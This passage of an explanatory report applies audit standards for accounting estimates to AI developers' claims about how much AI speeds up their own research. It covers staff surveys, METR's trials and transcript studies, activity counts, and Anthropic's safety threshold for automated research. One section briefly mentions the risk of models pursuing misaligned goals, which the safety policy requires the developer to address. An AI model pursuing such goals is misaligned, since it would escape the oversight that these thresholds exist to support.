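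METR is considering several changes, each with a drawback. It could run shorter and more intense experiments and possibly pay more. It could assign fixed tasks, which would stop people from holding any back but would make the trial less like their normal work. Or it could randomize people instead of tasks, so that some work entirely without AI. People would then withhold fewer tasks, but more of them would refuse to join, and the results would be noisier.

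An AI company could avoid some of this because it can tell its employees which tasks to do without AI. It would lose a lot of output, though, and the loss grows with the speedup. If AI makes a researcher four times as productive, a week without it loses three quarters of that week's output. Chan and colleagues include trials among their proposed metrics but rate them as only moderately feasible. They warn that results are hard to compare over time because participants' skills differ from one trial to the next. METR partly addressed this by including ten returning developers, but a sample of ten gives a wide confidence interval.

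According to METR's survey report, most of the relevant experiments apart from METR's own two trials date from 2024 or earlier. Those experiments predate agents that can work for hours on their own. METR's trials are the best evidence of what happens when people work without AI, but the participants were mostly software developers outside AI companies.

### Estimating the missing hours from transcripts and code

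Much of the work people do with coding agents leaves a written record. METR (2026) tried using such records in place of a trial. It used 5,305 transcripts that seven of its technical staff produced in January 2026 with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent.

The method first measures the time people spent. It divides the day into ten-minute windows and counts each window in which the person typed at least one message, counting it only once even if several agents were running. To estimate the time without AI, one AI model summarizes the transcript, and another reads the summary together with the code and estimates how long an experienced software engineer with full knowledge of the project would have needed for the parts that succeeded. Failed work, abandoned work and time spent setting up the agents all count as zero in this estimate. Dividing the estimated time without AI by the measured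 time gives a time savings factor.

For the seven staff, the factor ranged from about 1.5 to about 13. METR calls it a soft upper bound on how much AI helped them and expects the true productivity multiplier to be substantially lower. One reason is that the transcripts cover only the work people chose to give to an agent. A researcher who spends four hours coding with a factor of 4 and four hours in meetings with a factor of 1 does 20 hours' worth of work in 8, for an overall factor of 2.5. Another reason is that people do things they would otherwise skip. METR looked at eight changes one staff member made to shared code and found that 3.5 of them, with about 47% of the estimated hours, would not have happened without AI.

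METR checked the AI model's estimates against 34 estimates by people. On average, the two were within a factor of two or three of each other, and the model's was usually higher. This is a weak check because the human estimates were also guesses. In 26 of the 34 cases, staff estimated how long the work in their own transcripts would have taken by hand, without having done it that way. An auditor would call this corroboration by a second estimate. Comparing the method with a randomized trial would properly test it, and METR lists this as a next step.

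The measured time has errors too. Reading an agent's code for half an hour without typing adds nothing to the recorded time, which makes the factor too high. If someone types one short message and goes to lunch, that adds ten minutes and makes the factor slightly too low. The staff member with the highest factor kept an average of at least 2.3 main agents running, while the others averaged between about 1 and 1.5. Running more agents may well explain part of the difference in factors, but METR could not tell whether the extra work was worth much.

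Epoch AI, a nonprofit that tracks AI progress, applied a similar method to public data. It studied 41 core contributors to the repository of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and had three AI models estimate how long an engineer without AI would have needed for each merged pull request (a proposed change that the project has accepted). In the second quarter of 2026, 8.2% of the days on which someone contributed had more than 24 hours of estimated work. The figure was 2% a year earlier, but that was only two of 101 days. The third quarter of 2025, at 0.7% of 422 days, is a better baseline, and the rise since then looks real.

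The size of the speedup is much less certain. The three models agreed closely on which changes were bigger, but on the typical change the highest estimate was 2.5 times the lowest, so the method is better for measuring trends than levels. Even the trend could partly reflect longer code, if agents write more lines than a person would for the same result and the models' estimates rise with length. Epoch also assigns hours only to days on which a contributor committed code, so someone who worked for four days and committed on the last appears to have done all the work in one day. Like METR, Epoch treats its figures as an upper bound on the time saved. But the repository is public, so anyone can repeat the analysis, which outsiders cannot do for any of the companies' internal figures.

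The estimates also depend on whether the AI's work succeeded. The Decoder reports that Anthropic cut its productivity forecasts roughly in half after its first systematic analysis of how often Claude fails. The analysis covered a million chat conversations and a million transcripts from Anthropic's programming interface, and it found that success rates fell as the work became more complex. One assumption about failures therefore changed the forecasts by a factor of about two, a difference that would almost always be material in a company's accounts.

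Chan and colleagues propose software that automatically tracks how researchers divide their time, though they note the privacy concerns. It would replace METR's ten-minute windows with a record closer to a timesheet, but the hours the work would have taken without AI would remain just as uncertain.

### Activity counts

Companies also publish counts of what their staff and agents do, which are much easier to verify. If Anthropic states how much code its engineers merged in a quarter, an auditor can rerun the query, trace a sample of changes back to the people who made them, and check the number of engineers against the payroll.

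Anthropic reported in *When AI builds itself* that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Near the beginning of the article, it gives the baseline as 2021–2025. The two baselines can't both be exactly right if output was already climbing in 2025, as Anthropic says it was. An auditor would have to determine which baseline the figure uses, but the data to do so exist.

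Eight times the code may not mean eight times the research, and Anthropic itself calls the figure "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain." Lines of code measure quantity, and Claude now writes more than 80% of the merged code, so an engineer who approves 800 lines from an agent may have achieved no more than one who once wrote 200 by hand. Work can also pile up at later stages. Anthropic found that human code review had become a new bottleneck. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of the research on AI-written software, describes the same pattern elsewhere. In data on 22,000 developers from the analytics company Faros AI, individual gains persisted, but review time, bugs per developer and incidents per change all grew several times faster than the gains.

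Counts become less reliable measures of productivity once people have a reason to raise them. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) is a study of a company whose technology chief told its developers in June 2025 to double their productivity within a year, measured by merged pull requests per engineer per month. An engineer can double that number by splitting each change in two. Anthropic says it doesn't reward people for lines of code. That claim is worth checking, because the eightfold figure would be weaker evidence of a speedup if it did.

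Some published figures combine a count with an estimate. Anthropic reports that in April 2026 Claude made over 800 fixes that reduced one class of errors a thousandfold, and that the same work would have taken a human four years. An auditor could count the fixes and confirm the fall in errors, but the four years are one engineer's estimate. They are also not time saved, because Anthropic presents the job as an example of work that would not have happened without Claude.

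OpenAI's main measure from September 2026 is a count of hours, 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday. At OpenAI's eight hours per workday, that is 24.8 agent-hours, about what a single agent would log per person if it ran around the clock. Before June 2026, the agents' total running time was below total human labor time. If the ratio were a speedup, OpenAI's research would have become roughly three times faster within a few months, and OpenAI does not claim anything close to that.

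An agent can also get much more or much less done in an hour than a person can. It may write in ten minutes what takes a person a day, or spend the night on an approach that nobody uses. OpenAI found that over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks needed at least one human intervention. It used an AI classifier to decide which tasks succeeded and left out those whose outcome was uncertain. If uncertain tasks fail more often than the others, the published success rates are too high. The basic count covers most but not all use of agents, and it treats everyone in the research organization as a "researcher", including people who manage projects.

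OpenAI's other figures have the same strengths and weaknesses. By mid-August, the median researcher used more than $600 a day of computing for agents, at the prices OpenAI charges customers, and the top tenth used more than $7,000. An auditor could confirm those amounts from usage logs, but they don't show what the company got in return, and the work presumably costs OpenAI less than its customers would pay. Researchers also post less in one of the main channels for asking other teams for technical help, which OpenAI links to agents answering the questions instead. That explanation is plausible, and the agents' answers probably save people time, but nobody has measured how much.

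Anthropic's R&D Automation Index uses a scale from Epoch AI, which has also broken AI research into more than sixty tasks. The scale runs from AL0, where AI has no part in the work, to AL5, where it works entirely on its own. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, AI at AL4 can complete most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises, which Anthropic describes as Claude "leading" the work. Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% of the work was at or above AL3, where AI does large portions of a task under close direction, and none was at AL5. Reuters' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* gives the starting point as 1% in March, but the trend is much the same.

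*Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), an article on the Chinese technology news site IT之家, describes how Anthropic built the index. Anthropic sampled about 15,000 July 2026 tasks from its work records, workplace chat and other documents, and sorted them into 542 categories at different levels of detail. Claude then investigated how people did each kind of task and how much AI was involved, and a separate Claude model assigned the level. An auditor could check the sample and have people rate some of the tasks again. But the index is harder to verify than a count of merged code, because the line between AL3 and AL4 is a matter of judgment and Anthropic's own model draws it. If careful raters often disagreed about which side of that line a task falls on, the 26% figure could change substantially.

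Even if the 26% is correct, it does not determine the speedup. Suppose it is a share of staff time. If the tasks Claude leads no longer took people any time and nothing else changed, the same staff would finish their work in 74% of the time, a speedup of 1 / 0.74, or 1.35. If supervising Claude took as long as doing the work, the speedup would be 1. The AL3 tasks, which make up roughly another two thirds of the work, could have become much faster or no faster. The index and the company's speed can therefore each rise without the other.

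Put side by side, the methods differ mainly in how much of the comparison someone actually recorded.

| Method | Observed | Assumed | Likely error, if read as a speedup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff survey | The answers of those who replied | People can judge how their work would have gone without AI, and understand the question in the same way | Too high |
| Randomized trial | Time on the same kind of task with and without AI | The people and tasks in the trial resemble those outside it, and the recorded times are right | Too low when people withhold tasks that AI speeds up most |
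| Estimate from transcripts | Typed messages and the work that agents produced | How long the work would have taken by hand, and that someone would have done it | Too high |
| Estimate from merged code | Accepted changes and their dates | The same, and that longer code took more effort | Too high |
| Merged code per person | Lines of code, authors and dates | A line is worth as much as it was before AI | Too high |
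| Agent-workdays per human workday | Running time of agents and staff numbers | An agent's hour has a fixed worth in human hours | Unclear |
| Share of work that AI leads | Sampled work records | The ratings are right, and a higher level of automation saves time | Unclear |

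## Risk and bias in an estimate

Auditors first judge how likely each estimate is to be materially wrong, and why, and then decide how much work it needs. If a company owes its staff a year-end bonus and pays it three weeks later, the payment shows what the amount should have been, and the auditor needs to do little more. But a bank's estimate of its bad loans can take a team of specialists weeks to audit. Both auditing standards call for more persuasive evidence when the risk is higher.

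*ISA 540 (Revised)*, a flowchart from the International Federation of Accountants, lists the steps of auditing an estimate in order. Auditors learn how the company makes its estimates, check how earlier ones turned out, and decide whether they need specialist help. They then assess the risks and choose their tests. After testing, they look for signs of bias.

### Inherent risk and control risk

Inherent risk is how prone a figure is to material error before anyone takes the company's own checks into account. Control risk is the chance that those checks would fail to prevent or catch the error. ISA 540 (Revised) requires auditors to assess the two separately. Suppose two banks hold identical loans, but only one has a team that reviews every assumption in the estimate and whose pay doesn't depend on lending. Inherent risk is the same at both banks. The auditor may treat control risk as lower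 at the bank with the team, but only after testing that the team does its job.

The three main factors that raise inherent risk are estimation uncertainty, complexity and subjectivity. An estimate is complex when it has many inputs, several sets of data or complicated relationships between them. It is subjective when the available knowledge doesn't settle a question and someone has to choose. AASC's *Philippine Standard on Auditing 540 (Revised)*, which adopts the full text of the standard, gives examples of estimates that are high on one factor and low on another. A company with thousands of products may need elaborate systems to estimate how much of its stock is obsolete, but little judgment. An estimate of the cost of a lawsuit may need almost no arithmetic but one very difficult judgment.

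An estimate can be wrong by being too small, so the size of a figure is not a risk factor. A company that sets aside nothing for a lawsuit it will probably lose has made a worse error than one that sets aside slightly too much. A speedup figure of 1.1 may therefore need as much testing as a figure of 4.

Auditors also have to separate estimation uncertainty from error, since they can ask the company to remove the error. Under ISA 540, imprecision that proper use of the method could eliminate is a potential misstatement. In a staff survey, no one can know how the year would have gone without AI, but the developer can rewrite a vague question to remove the uncertainty it causes. If respondents answered 4 because they were thinking only of the tasks where AI helps most, the developer couldn't excuse the result by saying that speedups are hard to measure.

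### Three estimates side by side

A loan-loss allowance is the amount a bank sets aside to cover the losses it expects on its loans. Suppose a bank has lent 10 billion, expects to lose 2% of it, and earns 400 million a year before tax. Its allowance is 200 million. If it had assumed 2.5%, the allowance would be 250 million and the year's pre-tax profit would be 50 million lower. That difference is well above the 20 million that many auditors would treat as material. The table compares this estimate with a fund's stake in a private software business and with a survey like the one Anthropic ran in March 2026.

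| | Loan-loss allowance | Level 3 stake in a private company | Speedup figure from a staff survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimation uncertainty | High, because losses depend on the future economy | High, because nobody trades the stake | Very high, because nobody will ever observe the year without AI |
| Complexity | High: models, years of loan records, several economic scenarios | Moderate: a short calculation with a few inputs | Low: an average of the answers |
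| Subjectivity | High in the economic forecast, lower in the loan records | High in the earnings multiple and the discount | Very high, because each respondent imagines the comparison |
| Help from the company's controls | Considerable for data and models | Some, if the valuers are independent of the fund's managers | Little, beyond how the company runs the survey |

A bank can't tell which of 50,000 borrowers will default, but it can predict losses for the whole group much better than for any one of them. Averaging 130 survey answers about AI speedup helps less, because it only cancels guesses that are too high against guesses that are too low. If most people overestimate how much AI speeds them up, as the participants in METR's 2025 trial did, the average will also be too high, however many people answer.

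Controls also work better against complexity than against subjectivity. A bank can program its systems to reconcile loan records every night, but a person has to review a judgment, and managers can ignore or overrule a person more easily than an automated check. At a large bank, auditors may be unable to gather enough evidence without testing the controls, because there is too much data to check directly. In a survey, controls could cover who received the question, how the company handled missing answers, and whether the people running it gain from a particular result. The twelvefold productivity figure in METR's review came partly from what The Indian Express describes as informal polls on Slack, which probably had few of these controls. Even a well-run survey can't control how accurately respondents imagine a year that didn't happen.

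Sometimes an amount is too uncertain to estimate reasonably. Accounting rules may then keep the figure out of the accounts and require the company to describe the uncertainty instead. No such rule exists for speedup figures, although OpenAI did something similar when it published its agents' hours without giving a speedup figure.

### When a risk is significant

Under ISA 540 (Revised), auditors place each estimate on a "spectrum of inherent risk". ICAEW's *The spectrum of inherent risk* (2021), a guide from the English chartered accountants' institute, describes this as more granular than the low, medium and high categories that auditors may already use. The standard contains no formula for placing an estimate on the spectrum. ICAEW concedes that firms struggle in practice to apply it consistently, and recommends staff training and written explanations. The idea has still spread beyond estimates,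 and ISCA, Singapore's institute of chartered accountants, has included it in the general wording of its auditing standards.

Risks near the top of the spectrum may be significant risks, which bring extra duties. ICAEW says the likelihood and size of an error don't both have to be high for a risk to be significant. For example, the risk of an unlikely error can qualify if the error would wipe out a year's profit.

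The auditor must find out how the company controls each significant risk. An auditor who plans to rely on those controls must test them in the current year. An auditor who doesn't plan to rely on them must include tests of details and can't just check that this year's total looks plausible beside last year's. Tests of details examine the items behind a figure, for example by recalculating a model or comparing an assumption with published data.

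All three estimates in the table would probably qualify, provided the bank's loans and the fund's stake are large enough to matter. For a speedup figure, the case is strongest near a threshold. An error of 0.2 matters little to a reader if the true figure is 1.2, but if it is 1.9, the same error could make the developer appear to have doubled its pace. Tests of details on a survey could include recalculating the average from the individual answers and asking some respondents what they had in mind.

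### Management bias

Management bias is often unintentional, and under ISA 540 it is fraud only when management intends to mislead. Estimates that require more judgment leave more room for bias. The standard's guidance mentions motives such as meeting a profit target or a capital ratio, which measures a bank's own funds against its risks.

The guidance lists several indicators of possible management bias. Managers may change an estimate, or the method behind it, because they judge that circumstances have changed. They may choose assumptions that produce the figure they want, or show a pattern of optimism or pessimism. None of these is a misstatement in itself, but an auditor who finds one has to question the managers further and reconsider whether the evidence is sufficient.

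Bias can build up inside a single estimate. The fund's managers valued their software stake at 18 million, but they could have reported 23.8 million by choosing the highest defensible multiple and the lowest defensible discount. An auditor might accept each choice on its own, but together they raise the value by about a third. This is one reason the PCAOB requires auditors to evaluate significant assumptions in combination as well as individually.

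Bias can also build up across estimates. Suppose the bank makes six estimates that are each 5 million too favourable. Each error is well below its materiality of 20 million, but together they overstate its profit by 30 million. AS 2501 therefore requires auditors to evaluate bias in individual estimates and in aggregate. ISA 540 has a similar requirement, and its guidance says that bias may become visible only when auditors look at several estimates or several years together.

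Under AS 2501, auditors must also consider whether bias results from the cumulative effect of changes in estimates. Suppose the best estimate of the bank's allowance stays at 200 million for three years, and anything from 180 to 220 million would be reasonable. Before any change in the allowance, the bank's profit is 420 million in the second year and 360 million in the third. Managers who raise the allowance to 220 million in the second year and cut it to 180 million in the third can report a profit of 400 million both times. Every allowance is within the reasonable range, but investors see steady profit when it fell by 60 million. The third year's reported profit is 40 million too high, which is twice the bank's materiality.

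A bank that sets aside too much for loan losses can use the excess to hide a bad year later, which accountants call smoothing. In 1998, after a review by the Securities and Exchange Commission, SunTrust Banks cut its loan-loss allowance, which had been too large, by $100 million and raised its reported profits for 1994 to 1996. A bank close to the minimum capital that regulators require has a motive to set aside too little, because a larger allowance reduces its capital.

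Changes of method need similar attention, because a company can use them to move an estimate a little each year and give a sensible reason every time. AS 2501 requires auditors to find out why a company changed its method and evaluate whether the change was appropriate. Auditors can usefully check whether the reason existed before managers knew what the new method would produce, and whether successive changes all push the figure the same way.

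Auditors also have biases. The PCAOB's *Audit Focus* (2025), a staff guide, warns that they may anchor on management's estimate and give too much weight to evidence that confirms it. Anyone who reviews a speedup figure after reading the company's number could make the same mistakes.

### Incentives to report high and low speedups

Auditors need to know the incentives behind a figure to look for their effects, but an incentive is not evidence that anyone has biased the figure. A developer can have reasons to prefer a high speedup figure and reasons to prefer a low one at the same time.

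Investors can take a high figure as a sign that a company's lead will grow, and recruits can take it as a sign that they will get more done there than elsewhere. ETV Bharat notes that Anthropic invited METR in while it was preparing to sell shares to the public. Journalists may also make a figure sound stronger than the company did. OpenAI reported 3.1 agent-workdays of effort for every human workday, which Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, described as more than three days of research output. OpenAI benefits from this confusion of effort with output, whether or not it intended any.

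A high speedup figure can also support an argument for caution. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for the industry to slow down, and a large speedup makes that call more urgent. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, took a similar position that month. According to Kahn, Pachocki hoped voluntary slowdowns would become common and wanted developers' safety frameworks to become mandatory, with third-party auditors among those enforcing them. Researchers who want stronger safeguards may therefore lean toward high estimates for reasons unrelated to the share price.

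A low figure can spare a developer work, cost and delay. Under the version of Anthropic's policy in force in early February 2026, if a model had crossed the policy's main AI research threshold, the company would have had to write an affirmative case that identified the most immediate risks from models pursuing misaligned goals and explained how it had reduced them. A low figure might also attract less attention from regulators. If Pachocki's proposal became law, developers would benefit even more from a low figure, because the duties attached to a high one would no longer be voluntary.

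A developer that faces consequences under a rule based on its own speedup estimate is in a similar position to a bank near its minimum capital. But the bank's estimates, if biased, will usually lean in one direction at a time, while a developer can publish a high productivity figure and a low progress figure together. Both figures may be unbiased, since they measure different things. An auditor could test them by comparing the speedup the developer assumes in its safety documents with the one it uses to plan hiring and spending on computing power. ISA 540 requires auditors to make this kind of comparison between the assumptions behind an estimate and those the company uses in other parts of its business.

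### Anthropic's doubling threshold

Anthropic's safety threshold requires a sustained doubling of progress that can plausibly be attributed to AI. The company has changed the definition over time and records policy changes in a public log (Anthropic, 2026). In March 2025 it split its thresholds for AI research into two, one for models that could fully automate entry-level research and one for models that could cause dramatic acceleration. When it rewrote the policy in February 2026, it described a doubling as compressing two years of 2018–2024 progress into one. On 2 April it clarified that this meant progress in aggregate AI capabilities, not researcher productivity.

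By Redwood's formula, staff who work twice as fast raise overall progress by a factor of only about 1.3. Anthropic's March poll put the productivity gain at around 4, which would exceed the threshold if it referred to productivity. Under the clarified definition, that gain raises overall progress by a factor of about 1.75.

Anthropic said that readers had found the earlier wording unclear and that the change did not significantly alter the policy's substance. That seems right, because "two years of progress" reads more naturally as a statement about AI than about staff. An auditor would still ask for dated records showing that Anthropic had applied the same reading before it saw the poll.

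The clarified definition also leaves room for judgment. Redwood considered exponents from 0.3 to 0.7 somewhat plausible for labor. With a productivity gain of 4, the research speedup would be between about 1.5 (4^0.3) and 2.6 (4^0.7). Redwood attributes only two thirds of progress to research, so the overall speedup would be between about 1.3 and 2.1. A company could therefore get a figure above or below its threshold by choosing an exponent that a reasonable specialist might accept.

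Anthropic's published findings moved closer to the threshold over 2026. In February, Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the earlier version of the threshold, but wrote that ruling this out was "becoming increasingly difficult" and required more subjective assessments than it would like. In April, it estimated that the overall multiplier for Claude Mythos Preview was below 2. In August, it still believed that its models had not reached the threshold.

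Outsiders disagreed about whether Anthropic had crossed the threshold by August. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. Ajeya Cotra of METR went further about the autumn, writing in a comment quoted by thezvi that, from her reading of METR's report and Anthropic's policy, it looked as though the company had already crossed the threshold.

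The September system card for Claude Opus 5.5 gives a figure of at least 1.5, which does not by itself rule out 2. The choice of data also matters. A system card for one of Anthropic's Haiku models put the acceleration in benchmark scores at about 1.7, and thezvi attributes METR's higher figure of 1.9 to the inclusion of newer internal models. Those ratios include every cause of faster progress. METR's range for the overall acceleration was about 1.3 to 3, so an auditor who relied on it could not call a figure of 1.7 or 2.2 misstated.

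In November, one amendment to the prospectus warned that the company "may imminently meet" the threshold, as Zinner reports. The next stated that it had met the threshold, a day after the card for Claude Mythos 5.2 judged that model still short of it. This does not breach the definition, because the determination rested partly on expected progress, which the policy allows. But an auditor would ask why expected progress had not led to the same determination in August.

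An auditor would be suspicious of a company that repeatedly reports figures just under a limit, and METR's doubts about August add to that suspicion. But independent researchers had expected less acceleration than Anthropic reported. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood had forecast a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 for the year, according to thezvi, and Redwood's April guess about Anthropic's staff implies an overall speedup of about 1.2. Anthropic also declared the threshold met before, by its own account, any current model had clearly reached it, which is hard to explain if it wanted to stay below the threshold. The share sale complicates this, because Anthropic could be sued for concealing a known risk in its prospectus, and reporting doubled progress there may attract buyers.

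According to ETV Bharat, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said on 5 November that the company planned to publish within weeks its own analysis of its pace and of where it stood against the policy. A reviewer could compare the reasons in that analysis with those Anthropic recorded when it made its earlier determinations.

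## Testing the company's method, data and assumptions

Once auditors know where an estimate is most likely to be wrong, they can retrace how the company made it. Under AS 2501 they evaluate the method, test the data, identify the significant assumptions, and judge whether those assumptions are reasonable individually and together. The guidance in IAASA's *ISA (Ireland) 540 (Updated October 2023)* (2023), the Irish audit regulator's edition of the international standard, recommends this approach where last year's estimates turned out well, where accounting rules prescribe the method, or where a company processes many small, similar items. The guidance also recommends it where neither of the other two approaches is practical. This is probably true of most speedup figures, because outsiders rarely have enough access to develop their own figure and no later event will reveal the true one.

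### A stake valued from its cash flows

Suppose a fund owns a private business that rents out warehouses. The fund expects the business to produce 10 million in cash next year and 3% more each year after that. It divides next year's cash by the discount rate, which is the yearly return a buyer would demand, less the growth rate:

value = 10 ÷ (discount rate − 3%)

This is a short way of adding up the cash from every future year, with later years counting for less. At a discount rate of 12% the business is worth 10 ÷ 0.09, or 111 million. At 14% it is worth 10 ÷ 0.11, or 91 million. Raising the rate by two percentage points lowers the value by 18%, and no market shows which rate is right.

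The auditor first checks whether the method suits the business. Fair value rules permit companies to discount future cash flows, but this formula assumes steady growth forever. That assumption is reasonable for rented warehouses but not for a two-year-old software company. If the fund also valued the business at 95 million using a multiple of earnings, the PCAOB requires the auditor to find out why the fund preferred the method that produced 111 million.

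The auditor then tests the data. The fund's 10 million is last year's 9.7 million plus 3%, and the auditor can trace the 9.7 million to leases and bank statements. If 0.7 million of it turns out to be a one-off payment from a tenant who left early, the recurring cash is 9 million, next year's is 9.27 million, and the value at 12% is 103 million. The fund has then overstated the business by 8 million because of a data error, not estimation uncertainty. The auditor also has to check that the data are complete, because a list of leases may omit an empty warehouse that still costs money to heat and insure.

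The significant assumptions are the discount rate and the growth rate. Under AS 2501, an assumption is ordinarily significant if small changes to it move the estimate a lot, if it is open to manipulation, if it involves unobservable data, or if it depends on what the company intends and is able to do. The discount rate meets at least three of these tests. The growth rate meets the first, since cutting it from 3% to 2% lowers the value from 111 million to 100 million.

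The auditor can check each part of the discount rate separately. Suppose the fund started from a 4% yield on government bonds, added 5 points for the risk of owning businesses in general, and added another 3 because this business is small and hard to sell. The auditor can look up the 4% and compare the 5 points with published estimates, although those differ. Nobody publishes the right figure for the last 3 points, and using 5 instead would raise the rate from 12% to 14% and lower the valuation from 111 million to 91 million.

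The auditor can still test that part indirectly by checking whether the fund used 12% for its other warehouses, what rate its managers used when they decided how much to pay for this business, and what returns buyers of similar businesses have recently accepted. Because this is a fair value, the auditor also has to consider whether other buyers would make the same adjustments. These comparisons could show that 7% or 20% is unreasonable, but they probably couldn't show whether 12% or 14% is right.

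Two assumptions can each be reasonable and still be inconsistent with each other. If the 3% growth rate includes inflation and the discount rate doesn't, the formula overstates the value. If the growth depends on building more warehouses, the cost of building them has to be deducted from the cash flow. Small favourable choices also compound. Raising growth to 4% and lowering the discount rate to 11%, each a change of one point in the fund's favour, increases the value from 111 million to 143 million.

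According to PCAOB staff who inspect the auditors of smaller companies, a common deficiency is testing significant assumptions only by asking about them, redoing the arithmetic, or both. For the warehouses, that would mean confirming that 10 ÷ 0.09 is 111 and writing down the manager's reasons for choosing 12%. To discourage this, AS 2501 replaced "corroborate" with "evaluate" and "compare" in some requirements, according to the SEC's *Public Company Accounting Oversight Board; Order Granting Approval of Auditing Standard 2501* (2019). The wording matters because an auditor who only wants support for 12% can usually find a sale that fits it.

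Finally, the auditor looks at how the managers chose one number and what they tell readers about the other possible numbers. Under the international standard, managers who never calculated the value at 10% or 14% may have to do so if the auditor asks. If their response is inadequate, the auditor develops a separate figure or range as far as practicable and considers whether the company's controls are deficient.

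The auditor can verify the arithmetic, last year's cash, the leases, the bond yield and the fund's consistency with its past decisions. The 3 points for size and difficulty of sale, and how fast rents will grow in twenty years' time, remain matters of judgment.

### The programme for a staff survey

The same steps work for a survey of how much AI speeds up a company's staff. The method has to fit the written criterion. If the criterion is serial labor acceleration but the company asks staff how long this month's tasks would have taken without AI, the survey measures something else, however well the company ran it. The auditor would need the exact question, any introduction that respondents saw, and earlier drafts. Drafts matter because wording alone moved the median gain in value in METR's survey from 1.4 to 2, so a company that piloted two versions could publish the one whose result it preferred.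 The auditor could also ask twenty respondents to explain how they arrived at their answers.

The list of people invited to answer a survey is part of the data an auditor should test. Redwood Research would rather hear from employees who understand the different meanings of uplift than from an unbiased sample, and it believes that reasonably informed Anthropic employees would put the company's speedup closer to 1.5 than to 4. If that is right, the choice of whom to ask could change the figure by more than any error in the calculation. Either kind of sample is defensible, but the company should be able to show that it chose one, and why, before it saw the answers. METR describes Anthropic's poll of 130 people as a Slack poll, so an auditor would want a list of everyone who could see it, to compare with the payroll.

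People who didn't answer are harder to deal with. Suppose 400 people saw a poll, 130 answered with a geometric mean of 4, and the other 270 would have said 1.5. The geometric mean for all 400 would be about 2.1. When auditors write to a company's customers to confirm what they owe and some don't reply, the auditors look for other evidence, such as a later payment. An auditor of a survey could follow up with a random sample of nonrespondents, but would get only more opinions, with no payment to check them against.

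Exclusions need a written rule, and METR published its own. It gave each respondent points for anomalies, such as working hours totaling far more than 100%, and removed the 10 of 359 people who scored more than 5. Anyone with the answers could repeat this. But an auditor would notice that the rule treats falling and rising answers differently. A person who reported that AI's contribution had fallen by half since 2025, and expected it to halve again by 2027, would get six points for that alone and be excluded, while a person who reported a twentyfold rise would get none for it. METR reasonably suspected falling answers, since the tools have improved. The effect also looks small, because METR found that most of its central results did not depend on where it set the cutoff, although the median for speed could. The same rule might matter a great deal in a poll of 16 people.

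The choice of average can matter as much in a small sample. The 16 staff in the poll for Claude Opus 4.6 reported gains between 30% and 700%, with a mean of 152%, or a speedup of about 2.5. If only one person answered 700%, the mean of the other fifteen was about 115%, or a speedup of 2.2. That one answer would have barely affected the median. METR suggests that a geometric mean makes sense if people's errors are multiplicative, meaning they are about as likely to double the true figure as to halve it. It adds that the deeper problem, which no average solves, is how to get from individual answers to the pace of AI progress. An auditor can at least check that the company chose its average in advance, and calculate the other averages.

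A survey figure rests on several significant assumptions, including that people can judge how their work would have gone without AI and that those who answered are like those who didn't. A figure for speed also assumes that people would have done the same tasks without AI. METR gives an example more extreme than the researcher's dashboard. An academic spends 4 hours of a 40-hour week on a small website that would have taken 30 times as long by hand. If AI didn't speed up the other 36 hours, the speedup for the week is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 30, or 3.9, though the gain in value may be close to nothing. The assumption about tasks changes the answer almost fourfold, compared with the 18% difference that the two discount rates made to the value of the warehouses.

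### The programme for a timing study

In a timing study, a company records how long tasks took with AI and estimates how long they would have taken without it. METR's analysis of its own staff's transcripts was one such study. The recorded time is data, while the estimated time is an assumption, like the discount rate in a fair value measurement.

The auditor would first ask where the tasks came from. If staff nominated them, the sample probably contains the most impressive ones. A better design defines the full set beforehand, such as every change the company accepted into its code in September, and samples from it at random. The auditor can then repeat the draw. The auditor should also trace agent sessions from the raw logs to the study, because the logs include sessions that produced nothing usable. If the study omits the hours people spent on those sessions, its figure covers only the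 successes.

The company needs a separate rule for counting the time engineers spend waiting for an agent. Suppose an engineer spends 10 minutes writing instructions, an agent works for 50 minutes, and the engineer spends 20 minutes checking the result. The job would have taken 2 hours by hand. The speedup is 1.5 if all 80 minutes count, and 4 if only the engineer's own 30 minutes of work count. The first figure is right if the engineer watched the screen while waiting, and the second is right if the engineer did something equally useful. A company that applies one rule to everybody assumes that all its engineers use waiting time in the same way.

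METR's 2025 trial shows how closely someone can check such records. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, collected the developers' screen recordings and labelled 143 hours of them, in steps of about ten seconds, as writing code, reading, prompting an AI system, waiting for it, and so on. When they could use AI, the developers spent about 4% of their time waiting for it, so the idle rule hardly matters there. It would matter much more now that agents can work for hours on their own. The researchers also compared the developers' reported times with the length of the recordings. On the same tasks, AI made the work 24% slower by the reported times and 25% slower by the recordings, so the developers' timekeeping seems to have been good enough.

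Developers' estimates of time without AI were less reliable. Before starting, they forecast how long each task would take by hand, and for the tasks they then did by hand, the correlation between forecast and actual time was 0.59. They could tell long tasks from short ones reasonably well, but a speedup figure also depends on whether the estimated times are too high or too low. If an engineer thinks a one-hour job would have taken two hours, the calculated speedup doubles. An auditor could ask a second engineer for an estimate without showing them the first, but two engineers who both overrate AI in the same way would agree and both be wrong.

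The significant assumptions are that the estimated times are right, that the sampled tasks represent the rest, and that people used the waiting time as the idle rule supposes. Like a survey about speed, the study also assumes that people would have done the same tasks without AI. To test the estimated times properly, an auditor would need to have people do some of the tasks without AI. Assigning those tasks at random would make the test a trial.

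### The programme for a randomized trial

An auditor can check the most when a speedup figure comes from a trial. Becker and colleagues had developers list their tasks and forecast the time for each before a simulated coin flip decided whether they could use AI on it. An auditor can check that the task descriptions and forecasts are dated before the assignment. The developers finished 136 tasks with AI allowed and 110 without. A fair coin produces a split at least that uneven about one time in nine, so the imbalance isn't suspicious. The researchers assigned 25 early tasks in a different way. They report that the result doesn't depend on including them, which an auditor could confirm by rerunning the analysis without them.

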